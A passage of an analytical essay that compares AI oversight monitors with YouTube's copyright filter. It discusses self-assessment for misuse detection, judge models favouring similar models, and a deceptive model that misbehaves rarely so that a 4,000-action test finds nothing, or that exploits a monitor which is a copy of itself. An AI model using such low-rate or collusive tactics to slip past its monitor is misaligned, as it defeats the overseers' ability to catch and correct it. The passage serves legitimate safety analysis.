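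*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that uses the riskier format. After each response, Claude gets a short instruction to assess the conversation for safety. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text. On Claude Fable 5, the self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. It also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

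That is good evidence that self-assessment helps as an extra layer. It is weaker evidence that Claude isn't lenient with itself, because the user is mainly at fault in a misuse case, and Claude may have less to excuse than when it has overstepped on its own initiative. The comparison with another classifier also leaves out any harm that both missed.

### Would a different model be a better judge?

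A developer could use a different model as the monitor, but a different model may still resemble the one it judges. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured resemblance by how often two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. In its simplest form, the measure is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

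Two models that are each 90% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if their errors were unrelated. If the actual figure is 91%, their similarity is 0.5.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model's answers right 71% of the time and a Llama model's 67%, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

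Even models from different companies tend to be wrong on the same questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because forecasters who independently give an upset a 10% chance will all be far off if it happens. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that such measurements depend on what counts as independence and on which models and questions the researchers choose.

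Other studies found little or no favouritism. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, but older Claude models hardly did and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong pattern when leading models graded answers about child safety. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a judge did not favour text from a model with the same weights. Apparent favouritism can also reflect a real difference in quality, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes, though Khullar and colleagues avoided that problem by holding the action fixed. So a related monitor isn't always lenient, but a developer can't assume that its monitor is impartial without testing it on the agent it will watch.

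If the test finds a bias, the developer can try to correct it by changing the model, an option YouTube doesn't have with a self-interested record label. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reported that altering the internal activity of models judging summaries reversed up to 97% of their unjustified preferences for their own work. But according to *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction*, training a model to recognise its own writing tripled the rate at which it favoured itself.

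### Is copyright the wrong comparison altogether?

Copyright filters deal with people who post videos and, at worst, steal songs. An AI monitor might one day face a capable model that understands the monitor and waits for a good moment to misbehave. An average error rate would be little help against such a model. If it misbehaved in one action out of 100,000, a test of 4,000 actions would have about a 96% chance of finding nothing. Ten million actions in ordinary use would still include about 100 attacks. A developer who had learned from the wrongly flagged pianists to worry about false alarms might see the clean test and mistakenly loosen the monitor.

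Current models don't seem able to act at such low rates. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to take a harmless action 1% of the time, with 4,000 trials in each setting. Neither Mythos 5.1 nor the other models tested took the action even once unless the prompt supplied something random or a method for generating randomness. That makes the danger less immediate, but a model could wait for a rare situation instead of choosing at random.

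The best reply is that much of what went wrong on YouTube came from bad ownership data, claimants' incentives and the dispute procedure rather than from a failure to recognise songs. AI monitoring has the same kinds of problems. Monitors may lack information about who owns a file, the company that sells the agent also sets the monitor's threshold, and developers rely on their own models to check their models. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi relays Peter Wildeford's concern that Claude models, including Opus 4.6 itself, did much of the evaluation of Opus 4.6, and that Anthropic, under time pressure, used the model to debug its own evaluation infrastructure.

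This reply is convincing for agents that overstep while trying to help. It is less convincing for a model that sets out to deceive its monitor, because the two may be copies of the same model, and no uploader has had that advantage against Content ID. But the ordinary faults would help that model too, since a monitor that can't identify who owns a file will miss a deliberate theft as easily as an accidental one.
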